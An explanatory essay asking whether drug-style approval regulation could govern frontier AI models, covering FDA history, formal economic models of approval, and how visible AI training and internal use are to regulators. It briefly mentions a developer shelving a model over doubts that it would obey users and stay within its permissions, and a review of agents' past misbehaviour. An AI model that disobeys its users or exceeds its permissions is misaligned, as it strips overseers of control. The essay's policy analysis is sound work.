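# Can approval regulation designed for drugs be applied to frontier AI?

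## What approval regulation is and why it is proposed for AI

Under approval regulation, a firm may not market a product until a regulator has judged the results of required tests and approved it. The standard example is American drug law, under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on every new medicine before patients can buy it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does much the same for new types of aircraft. Over the past ten years, lawyers, computer scientists, heads of AI companies and a senior White House official have suggested similar regulation for artificial intelligence, or at least for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a 2024 paper, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether it could work for these models.

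*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, describes a regime in which a firm cannot sell a product "without explicit approval from a regulator on the basis of experiments". The firm must run experiments on the product, because otherwise the regulator would be granting permits based on paperwork or reputation. The regulator can then veto the sale, depending on the results. Without that power, the firm could publish a bad result and sell the product anyway.

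People discussing AI often confuse approval with several milder tools that resemble it. Registration records information, as when a car owner tells the state who owns the car, but the state does not test the car as part of registration. Licensing of persons certifies someone's competence, as when a medical board admits a doctor to practice and then leaves the doctor to choose treatments. Inspection examines premises and working methods, usually while the goods are already on sale, as when FDA inspectors visit drug factories. Liability applies after the damage, when an injured patient sues the manufacturer, although the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make manufacturers careful beforehand.

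Notification comes closest to approval. The firm tells the regulator what it plans to do, waits for a fixed time, and goes ahead unless the regulator objects, whereas under approval it must wait until the regulator agrees. The drug system uses notification for applications to begin testing in humans. Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process* says researchers may start recruiting 30 days after the FDA has received the application, or once they have met all of the agency's requests.

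Approval regulation applies before a product is released (ex ante), while liability and product recalls apply afterward (ex post). One argument for approval, the stricter tool, is that it gives regulators more leverage over companies. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, traces the FDA's strength to its power to keep drugs off the market. A drug company cannot sell a drug until it satisfies the agency, whereas large technology firms can treat regulatory fines as a routine expense. The institute also found that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale.

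### How a drug gets approved

American drug law did not at first require approval. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the FDA had recovered the remaining stock. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. As Salvador recounts, the Act gave the agency only 60 days to refuse. If the agency did not act in that time, the drug could go on sale, so by the definition above the 1938 regime was nearer to notification than to approval.

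The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 closed that gap. They followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused birth defects. Most of these occurred outside the United States, because the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had turned down the American application. The amendments extended the review period to 180 days, required the agency's express consent before a drug could be sold, and required clinical trials to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

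Suppose a small company has a compound that seems to lower blood pressure. Under drug law, the company is the sponsor, which submits the drug and is responsible for it. It first studies dose and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. It then files an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal data, manufacturing information, plans for the human studies and any earlier results in people. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review the application.

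The team can impose a clinical hold, which blocks the trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators and too little information in the application about the risks. The agency can also halt an ongoing study when new safety reports come in. Holds are rare. More often, the reviewers send comments on the trial's design, and the sponsor may ignore these comments as long as the trial meets federal standards.

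Testing in people then usually runs through three phases. The same guide gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

In Phase 1, researchers find out how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase 2 yields more data on side effects in people who have the disease, but it is too small to show that the drug helps them. Phase 3 tests whether it does, and is more likely to catch side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Multiplying the percentages shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3.

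The guide's instruction to bring adequate data from two large controlled trials is out of date. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders made one such trial the norm, provided that the sponsor adds confirming evidence, such as results from animal models or from a related disease (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The change was smaller in law than in practice, because Congress had stopped insisting on two trials in 1997 (*One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn).

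The sponsor then submits a New Drug Application containing the dossier, which is the test results and other evidence on which the regulator bases its decision. Reviewers aim to act within ten months, or within six for a drug that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. A pilot programme aims to cut review times to one or two months for companies whose products match national health priorities.

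The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports 46 novel drug approvals in 2025, close to the ten-year average of about 47. Novel drugs are those never before approved or marketed in the United States. Approvals have come faster in 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, and Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an independent tracker, lists 57 by 24 November.

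The agency refuses fewer drugs at this last stage than its veto power might suggest. Of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, 39 were approved in the first round of review, and the agency sent 19 refusal letters for 18 novel drugs. Refusals are limited because most weak candidates have already failed in trials and sponsors consult the agency throughout development, not because the agency is lenient. In 2025, sponsors sent it about 12,300 trial protocols and more than 4,500 meeting requests. Much of the veto's effect seems to occur before the agency uses it, because it influences which drugs firms pursue and how they test them. Formal models of approval try to capture this effect.

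Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale. Phase 4 studies follow several thousand patients, and regulators rely heavily on them for some drugs. Of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025, 11 went through an accelerated track, in which the agency accepts an indirect sign that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The sponsor must then confirm the benefit in further studies, and the FDA may withdraw the drug if the sponsor cannot. Doctors and insurers provide another check because they can decline to prescribe a drug or pay for it.

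### How a frontier model is made and released

A frontier model's behaviour is determined by a very large set of numbers called its weights. The developer, the organisation that trains the model and would have to apply for its approval, sets these numbers by training the model on huge quantities of text, computer code and images, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further training teaches the raw model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody specifies the model's abilities in advance, and some of them appear abruptly as models grow. The developer therefore has to run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what the model can do or tends to do. Meanwhile, staff can use the model inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, well before any customer sees it. To release the model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers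 and sell access, with filters and some monitoring of use. It can also publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. After release, the developer continues to retrain the model, change its standing instructions, connect it to new tools and adjust the filters.

Two things in this account have no close parallel with drugs. First, the finished weights amount to a single computer file, as Salvador notes, and anyone who obtains it is in much the same position as the company that paid for the training. Second, a model can be useful, and possibly dangerous, before it reaches any market, whereas a pill in a company's storeroom affects nobody.

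Developers sometimes hold a model back. In spring 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a handful of partner companies, having shown that it could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). That autumn OpenAI shelved its newest model after testing, over doubts about whether it would obey users and stay within its permissions, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Unlike Massengill in 1937, both companies tested their product and then held it back. But each company chose the tests, read the results and made the decision itself. Approval regulation would give that decision to a regulator.

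### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the White House

The proposal predates the current generation of chatbots. In a blog post, Andrew Tutt (2016), a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, suggested keeping especially complex and risky algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. His law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) developed the idea. The agency it proposed would mostly set standards and require disclosure, and would demand approval only for certain complex and dangerous algorithms. It would approve these only if they were "safe and effective for their intended use" and had satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

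Tutt mainly argued that machine-learning systems fail in ways their makers can neither foresee nor fully explain afterwards. One of his examples was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" in a category called "U.S. Cities". Its programmers could only guess why. On this view, courts would struggle to deter or compensate for such harms, so an expert agency should review products before release. The argument about unpredictability applies well to frontier models. The phrase "intended use" fits them poorly, because Tutt had in mind products with one job, such as self-driving cars, and a general-purpose model may both draft contracts and search for security holes.

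Two witnesses proposed forms of approval regulation for AI at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and for specific tests that a model must pass before release.

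Altman's licence resembles a doctor's because it attaches to whoever does the work. The tests on each model are what would make his scheme a kind of approval. He also gave a reason to think oversight would be manageable. GeekWire reported him as saying that it should focus on the few companies able to train such models.

Montgomery disagreed with both men. As O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, she wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Her company had products to sell, but AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, came to a similar view a year later. It calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and finds that the FDA's methods translate most directly to finished applications, where someone can say what the product is for and check whether it works. Applying those methods to the underlying general model would require listing all the possible harms in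 advance, a problem the institute considers potentially intractable.

The institute does want to reproduce the FDA's effect on what companies know about their products. Drug companies learned how their drugs worked largely because they could not sell them otherwise, and AI developers now have little reason to be as forthcoming. But the institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and it has warned that such an agency could slide into "check-box certification" or fall under the influence of the firms it reviews.

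*Certified Safe*, also published in August 2024, is much more hopeful than the institute's study. It argues that developers already build models in a fairly standard sequence, so a regulator could attach checks to the steps, and that high training costs keep the number of models small. It also argues that a developer knows far more about its model than the government or the public does, and that compulsory experiments would narrow this gap.

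Salvador's main model is the FAA rather than the FDA. When a manufacturer proposes a new plane, the agency and the manufacturer decide together which ground and flight tests would show that that particular design is airworthy. A similar process may suit a product that has no established set of tests. But aviation regulators know reasonably well what a safe flight looks like, and *Certified Safe* itself names the lack of a specific and comprehensive list of safety requirements as a major obstacle for AI.

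Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject the whole approach. In an essay that AI Now quotes, they call AI licensing a recipe for technological stagnation that would make the United States lose its lead in computing. Approval regulation does delay good products as well as bad ones, and a review of six to ten months is long for the AI industry.

For a while the politics favoured the opponents. By July 2024 AI Now saw premarket enforcement of any kind as a distant prospect. Concern over Mythos changed that, at least briefly. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order for future models that might create security vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that such models should be released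 only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

Under approval regulation, a product cannot be released until it passes a test against a set standard. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June provided for a looser process, in which the government vets national security risks for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

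*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, called for an approval system modeled on the FDA's. According to IT之家's account of the interview, Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes a great deal of work and costs around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least such a requirement. But drug companies spend that money on trials whose form the FDA and the industry have settled over decades. AI has no comparable standard for which experiments would count as evidence.

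### What the analogy needs

The comparison holds only if frontier AI shares three features with drugs. One is observability, which means the regulator can see what firms are developing, which tests they run and what the results are. The FDA can see this largely because a sponsor must file an application before giving a new compound to people and must report serious side effects during the trial.

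Approval also requires identifiability, which means the regulator can specify exactly which product is under review, who is responsible for it and which harms count. For the blood pressure pill, all of this is on the first page of the application: one compound at a stated dose, for one condition, from one sponsor, judged by its effects on the patients who take it.

The remaining condition is concentration, meaning that few enough firms make the product for a regulator to know and review them all. The FDA receives over 3,000 applications a year to begin human testing, but many drugs drop out during trials, and the agency approves around fifty novel drugs a year. It can assign a team of specialists to each of these and spend most of a year reviewing it.

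## Why the three conditions matter: the theory of approval

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of approval that show what goes wrong when one of the three conditions is missing. In most of these models, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm pays for tests, decides whether to apply, and profits if the regulator approves. The regulator wants good products on sale and bad ones kept off the market, and must judge from the evidence.

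### The threshold rule

Suppose the public gains 1 from the release of a safe product and loses 4 from the release of a dangerous one. If p is the probability that the product is safe, approving it is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L/(G + L). A regulator that fears a loss of 40 instead of 4 would have to be almost 98% sure that the product is safe.

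Suppose half of all such products are safe, so the regulator starts from a probability of 0.5 (its prior). On that basis alone it should refuse approval. Now suppose it has a test that safe products pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 products, 45 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones pass. A product that passes is therefore safe with probability 45/55, or about 0.82, and the regulator approves it. The regulator has followed the rule perfectly, but it has still approved ten dangerous products and rejected five safe ones. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but changing the threshold can reduce one only by increasing the other.

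### A firm that knows more than the regulator

The firm in this example makes no choices, whereas the firm in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) makes several. (Carpenter later co-wrote the 2024 paper on AI.) In the 2007 model, the firm has done early research on a single product and knows whether the results were strong or weak. The regulator knows only how common each kind of product is.

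In each of the first two rounds, the firm can run a test, apply for approval or withdraw. In the third, it can only apply or withdraw. Each test costs money, and the regulator sees whether the test succeeded. Once the firm applies, the regulator approves or refuses and the game ends. An approved product earns the firm an amount equal to the product's quality, minus what the firm spent on tests and the application. The regulator gains only if the quality exceeds a fixed standard, k.

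Suppose, consistent with the model's conditions, that strong early results are equivalent to three successes in seven trials, weak ones are equivalent to two in seven, and the standard, k, is 0.44. Neither product meets the standard yet, since even three in seven is only 0.43. One public success raises the strong product to four in eight, or 0.50, which is above the standard. The same success raises the weak product only to three in eight, so it needs a second to reach four in nine, just above 0.44.

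After one success, the regulator wants to approve the strong product and refuse the weak one, but it cannot tell them apart. If strong products are common enough, it approves both. Otherwise, either the regulator refuses just enough early applicants that a firm with a weak product does no better by applying than by testing again, or no firm applies until after the second test.

Without the veto, no firm in this model would test its product, because tests cost money and any product earns something. The veto makes firms produce public evidence and leads some to give up. As Carpenter and Ting put it, the regulator can "skim" the best products from a pool that is unacceptable on average. It still cannot screen out products that fall just short, and the average approved product is often exactly at the standard.

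The model also implies that large firms, which can test cheaply, are more likely to win wrongful approvals after short development, and small firms after long development. A large firm with doubts would have kept testing, so the regulator trusts its early application more and approves more bad products. A small firm, for which tests are expensive, would have paid for a long series of them only if it was confident in its product, so the regulator trusts its late application.

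### Why a veto raises the standard of evidence

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies how much evidence a regulator can extract from a firm seeking approval. In the model, the firm initially knows no more about its product than the regulator does. The firm pays for research continuously, everyone sees the results, and both sides update their shared estimate of how likely the product is to be good. The firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. It stops research when the estimate is high enough to win approval or too low for more research to be worth the money.

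They compared three arrangements. In the first, the firm can ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must then accept or reject the product. The firm stops testing as soon as the estimate reaches the evaluator's threshold, 0.8 in the example above. If research were free and instant, all 50 safe products out of 100 would win approval, along with 12.5 dangerous ones on average. The public would gain 50 from the safe products and lose 50 from the dangerous ones, so approving products right at the threshold would give it no net benefit.

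In the second arrangement, the evaluator can answer "not yet". At the threshold it has nothing to lose by waiting, and the firm pays for the extra research, so it asks for more evidence. This veto makes firms test more, but the effect is partly offset because firms facing a higher standard give up sooner when early results are bad. The veto therefore produces more evidence about products that do well and less about those that start badly, some of which would have turned out to be good.

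For that reason, the evaluator does better in the third arrangement, where it announces a standard in advance and sticks to it. The best standard to announce is lower than the one it would otherwise require, because a lower standard keeps firms testing. Both sides gain from the promise, but it has to be binding, since the evaluator would prefer to ask for more once a firm has met the standard.

If research is free and delay does no harm, the third arrangement lets through every safe product and no dangerous one. Under realistic conditions the ranking can reverse. Henry and Ottaviani proved that if research is expensive enough, the first and weakest arrangement is best for society, counting both the firm's profit and the users' benefit, because vetoes keep too many good products off the market and delay the rest. Thierer and Chilson's complaint about stagnation therefore has a respectable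 basis in theory.

The proof assumes, however, that the evaluator bears the harm. In the first arrangement, doctors and patients decide for themselves and have every reason to insist on 0.8. A customer who buys access to an AI model has no such reason if the danger is that another customer will use the model to attack a power grid. Where the harm falls on outsiders, leaving the decision to buyers would set the threshold far too low.

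### Who bothers to apply

A test also affects which products companies submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) gave an example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing it, while an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to make $5 million from approval and spend $10 million on the trial, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million and applies. With the same test and twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

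Cutting the false pass rate to 0.5% would keep those companies out again. In general, they stay out only if the false pass rate multiplied by the value of approval is less than the cost of applying. On this reasoning, the FDA's move in 2026 from two large trials to one matters more for expensive drugs. Two independent trials, each with a 5% false pass rate, would let through one useless drug in 400, while a single trial lets through one in 20, unless the confirming evidence the agency now asks for makes up the difference.

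The extra cost of applying deters a firm, but money already spent on developing the product does not, since the firm cannot recover it by not applying. An AI developer that has paid for a training run and can have the model evaluated cheaply would have little to lose by applying, even if approval were uncertain.

A test can also be too strict. In a related model, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the firm choose both whether to apply and how large a trial to run. Each standard of proof sets a minimum quality below which firms do not apply. Tightening the standard raises that minimum, which may deter firms from seeking approval for good products that would earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases.

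### Hidden tests

In the models of Carpenter and Ting and of Henry and Ottaviani, the regulator sees every result. Suppose instead that the firm in the first example can run the test privately up to three times, stops at the first pass, and reports only that pass. A safe product will almost certainly pass at least once. A dangerous one fails all three times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, so the firm has a 49% chance of getting a pass to report.

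| Evidence | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, seen by the regulator, passed | 90% | 20% | 0.82 |
| A reported pass after up to three hidden tries | 99.9% | 48.8% | 0.67 |
| Two failures and then a pass, all seen | 0.9% | 12.8% | 0.07 |

A regulator that takes the report at face value will arrive at 0.82 and approve, letting through more than twice as many dangerous products as before. If the regulator knows about the practice, it will calculate 0.67 and refuse, even when a firm ran a single test and passed, because that firm's dossier looks the same as everyone else's. In both cases, the regulator can no longer rely on a reported test result to judge the product.

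The last row of the table shows that the regulator can correct this by learning only how many tests the firm ran. According to Henry and Ottaviani, private results do no harm if the firm can prove the results it shows and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. If the regulator knows that the firm ran three tests and the firm shows only one pass, the other two must have been failures, because the firm would have shown any other pass. The probability of safety is then 0.07. A complete register of tests would provide much of the benefit of a complete set of results, as long as nobody can forge a result or leave a test off the register.

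Repeated testing adds little risk if the regulator sees every result. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) gives rules under which a firm with an ineffective product cannot expect to profit, even if it may stop testing whenever it likes. The rules tie the firm's reward to a running total of evidence. In the example, each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5 and each failure divides them by 8. The regulator starts from even odds and needs odds of 4 to 1 to approve the product. By a standard theorem, the chance that a dangerous product reaches that level is at most one in four, however many tests the firm runs. Here it is actually about 21%, barely more than for a single test. If the firm can hide failures, the chance rises towards 100% as it keeps testing.

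Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009) offers an argument against making firms disclose everything. In the paper, the person judging the evidence cannot see how much research took place and is suspicious of gaps, so the researcher has to do more work to be believed and ends up revealing all of it. Since the extra research can benefit society, compulsory disclosure sometimes makes things worse. A regulator could apply the same suspicion here by demanding two passes. Two passes bring the probability of safety to 0.90 if the regulator knows that firms can manage at most three tries, but to only 0.62 if they can manage ten. The approach therefore works when the regulator has some idea of how many tests a firm could have run. A software test may be easy to hide and inexpensive to repeat, unlike a trial with 3,000 patients.

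All these figures depend on the assumption that repeated tests are independent. If a model gives nearly the same answers each time, a cheating developer gains less by rerunning a test, and the regulator learns less from a string of honest passes.

A regulator that sees only part of a firm's safety work can distort how the firm divides its effort. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency whose overseer can veto its rules but can observe only some of its effort. In the model, the agency does too much of the work that the overseer can see and too little of the rest. If the same holds for firms, a developer would concentrate on the evaluations that go into the dossier and neglect safety work that doesn't produce a score.

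### A product that is not the one tested

Carpenter and Ting use "firm" and "product" interchangeably because the firm in their model has only one product, which never changes. That simplification is harmless for a pill. But suppose the firm passes the test honestly with one version and then sells another. The regulator's figure of 0.82 applies to the first version, but the regulator needs a figure for the second.

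If the two versions are unrelated, the probability that the product is safe returns to 0.5. Even a small alteration can be enough to undo the approval. Suppose a change cannot make a dangerous product safe but has some chance of making a safe one dangerous. If that chance exceeds 2.2%, the probability of safety falls below 0.8. Stronger evidence would allow a larger risk. Two passes in a row bring the probability to 0.95, and the product could then tolerate a risk of about 16%. The product can therefore change after approval, as long as the regulator knows what has changed and roughly how much the change matters, and the dossier is strong enough to allow for the remaining doubt.

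Identifiability also means that the regulator must be able to identify the harms. The threshold of 0.8 came from a loss of 4, and a regulator that does not know whether the loss is 4 or 40 cannot know whether to require 80% or 98%. In the example, one pass is enough to reach 80%, but reaching 98% takes three in a row. If nobody can list the harms at all, it is unclear what the test should measure, and the 90% and 20% figures are meaningless. Finally, someone must be answerable. In all of these models, the party that pays for the tests is also the one that gains from approval, and the incentives disappear if someone can sell the product without applying for approval.

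### Firms with no future applications

Industry concentration is less evident in the models than the other two conditions. Carpenter and Ting model one firm that applies once, and Henry and Ottaviani model one product and one final decision. Neither model includes a queue of applicants or a regulator short of staff, so neither shows that approval requires a concentrated industry. The usual argument for that requirement is that a firm has too much to lose by cheating on one product if it will return with another next year.

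In the example, the strength of this discipline depends on the chance of exposure and the number of future applications at stake. If a firm suspects its product is dangerous and the regulator trusts what firms report, hiding failures raises the firm's chance of approval from 20% to 49%, a gain of 0.29 expected approvals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the firm, and that the regulator then refuses to consider its next few products. An honest application for an average product succeeds 55% of the time, so the firm loses 0.55 expected approvals with each lost application. Leaving out the cost of testing and the firm's impatience, cheating lowers the firm's expected number of approvals once six future applications are at stake. If the chance of exposure is 50%, two are enough. A firm with a single product has no future applications to lose, so this threat doesn't deter it,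 whatever the chance of exposure.

The argument weakens when one product matters far more than the later ones. If the current product is worth three times as much as each of its successors, it takes sixteen future applications to keep the firm honest. A developer might see its next release this way if it expects the first company with a certain capability to capture the market. The threat to refuse future applications must also be believable. Having few producers makes each one's future applications more valuable, but it also makes them harder to refuse. When the government itself relies on those producers, refusing to review a company's next six products would hurt the regulator too.

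*Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols* (Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) provides the nearest formal support. In its model, the regulator commits to a standard that depends on past test results, and the firm chooses how much effort to make and whether to submit. The regulator never learns the true quality of any product, but the prospect of later rounds can still lead the firm to work harder and submit more selectively. A two-period example shows that this discipline is possible, but does not measure how large it would be in a real industry.

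A second problem with many unfamiliar firms is that they can lower the regulator's prior probability that a product is safe. If entry is easy and attracts four dangerous products for every safe one, the prior is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and a single observed pass raises the probability only to 0.53. The regulator would then have to demand more tests from every firm. Offering a menu of tests with different rewards may partly solve this. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows that a regulator can design the menu so that each firm's choice reveals what it privately knows. The regulator could then learn something about applicants it has never met, though it would still have to review them all.

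### Assumptions and the record of the FDA

The models prove only that if a regulator with a known standard faces a firm that knows the rules, and both reason correctly from the evidence, vetoes lead firms to run tests, deter some weak applicants and leave a certain pattern of errors. The models take the size of the benefits and harms as given and assume that firms do not falsify results. They also assume that a product does nothing before approval, so refusing it always yields no benefit and no harm. That assumption is false for any AI model that its developer already uses internally. Henry and Ottaviani also treat approval as irreversible. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) drops this assumption by adding withdrawal and liability.

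Human regulators may not behave like the one in the theory. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment on a similar game, in which researchers choose their samples strategically to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from the predictions. It seems safer to assume that firms respond to incentives than that regulators draw the right conclusions from what firms send them.

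Henry and Ottaviani match their three arrangements to American history. Before 1938, firms chose when to go to market and doctors decided whether to prescribe. The 1938 Act let the FDA ask for more evidence, and after 1962 the agency could set standards in advance. The match is useful but loose. The 1938 Act still let drugs through by default, so the FDA's power to hold a drug back for more evidence was weaker than in the model. And in the basic model, a regulator that gains the power to commit to a standard should relax it, whereas in 1962 Congress also began to require proof of effectiveness. The theory can account for this if the regulator also counts the cost of research and high prices lead firms to run too many trials. But several things changed at once in 1962, so we cannot tell from the history which of them mattered.

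They also interpret the FDA's clinical hold as a standard set so high that research is not worth starting. Of 1,410 applications to begin human trials in 2013, the agency put 8.9% on hold and eventually let about half of the held trials proceed.

Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions on drug data. Of 16,723 drugs that had entered human testing, firms had submitted only 2,789, about one in six, which shows how much sorting takes place before the regulator decides anything. They used two proxies for wrongful approvals. The first was serious changes to a drug's label after approval, which affected half of a sample of 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985. The second was later withdrawal in at least one highly developed foreign country, which affected 6.1% of 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards.

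Among larger firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer such problems in both sets of data, as the model predicts. The model predicts the opposite for drugs with short development times, but the evidence for this was weaker and reached statistical significance only in a group of 18 drugs. The measures are also rough, because a label may change when a rare side effect appears after many patients have taken the drug, even if the original decision was sound on the evidence available at the time.

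These results may also fit the argument about future applications, since experienced firms have more to lose, but they cannot settle it. Carpenter and Ting measured experience by the number of earlier applications to begin human testing, and treated it as a sign that a firm can run trials cheaply. That number could equally reflect skill, or a reputation that the firm wants to protect.

Hossain and colleagues used approval data for three major categories of drug and found that the customary 5% standard of significance fits well with the median revenue in those markets, given their model's predictions about which firms will apply. Bates and colleagues, however, concluded that some FDA pathways may be open to exploitation in the most profitable categories. The two findings are compatible, because a standard that suits a drug with median revenue can still be too lenient for one that earns many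 times as much.

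## Observability: what a regulator can see of AI development

Observability has four parts. The regulator must know that development is under way, know which tests the firm runs, see the raw results rather than just the firm's summary, and have good reason to trust that a test shows how the product behaves in use.

### How drug law makes testing visible

Drug sponsors must apply to the FDA before testing a compound in people, so the agency learns of it years before anyone could sell it, although it sees little of the earlier laboratory work. The application includes a protocol that fixes in advance the number of patients, the dose and the endpoint, which is the outcome the trial is designed to measure. A sponsor free to choose its endpoint after the trial could measure many outcomes and report one that succeeded by chance. If a trial of a useless drug measures twenty outcomes, each with a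 5% chance of a false success, it will produce one false success on average.

The public can also follow drug trials through a register, now ClinicalTrials.gov, which Congress ordered in 1997. Under a 2007 law, sponsors must enter most trials after Phase 1 within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must generally post the results within a year of finishing. The FDA sees much more than the public does. Sponsors send it data on individual patients, which its statisticians can reanalyse, and its inspectors visit trial sites to compare the submitted figures with hospital records.

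Some drug trial results still go unpublished or are misreported. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that suggested success. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Registration has only partly solved the problem. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due on the American register, 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all.

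In the antidepressant case, however, the regulator had seen the failed trials that doctors and patients had not. An approval regime can work when the public sees much less than the regulator, but outsiders then have little ability to check the regulator's judgement.

### Whether a model is in development

No American law makes a developer ask permission before it trains a model, but a large training run is hard to hide completely, because somebody has to sell the chips, build the data centre and supply the electricity. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach the threshold and would draw something like 40 megawatts, enough for a small city.

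President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A regulator can judge the scale of an activity from its computing power more easily than its purpose. The same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. A developer can also add dangerous abilities to an existing model with much less computing than the original training took, and better methods keep lowering the amount needed for any given ability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. An outsider could not have confirmed this from the companies' electricity bills. Researchers have proposed chips that would record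 how their owners use them, but a regulator cannot yet rely on such records.

Internal deployment is even harder to see, because it need not involve a new data centre, a customer or an announcement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July. On that date, outsiders could not use the company's most capable model, which the report identifies only as "Model 2". It was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic reviews models before its own staff use them, but it designs and runs the review process itself.

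Outsiders can study how companies use AI internally if the companies let them in. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difficulty is therefore more legal than technical, since four rival developers were able to open their internal systems to the same outsider, but did so voluntarily and for one month.

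### Which tests a developer runs

A drug sponsor files a plan for each trial, but an AI developer chooses its own evaluations, can change them halfway through, and decides afterwards which results to publish. It may run the same evaluation on dozens of interim versions of a model before choosing one to release.

A register of AI tests would need a different design from the drug register because it would have far more runs to cover. Sponsors send the FDA thousands of trial protocols a year. OpenAI's review of past misbehaviour by its agents in the summer of 2026 covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No regulator could read a list that long. It could, for example, ask only for a record of every evaluation that the developer intends to use as evidence of safety, including the version tested and the number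 of attempts. The theory of approval suggests that a reliable count of attempts would remove much of the advantage of hiding failures.

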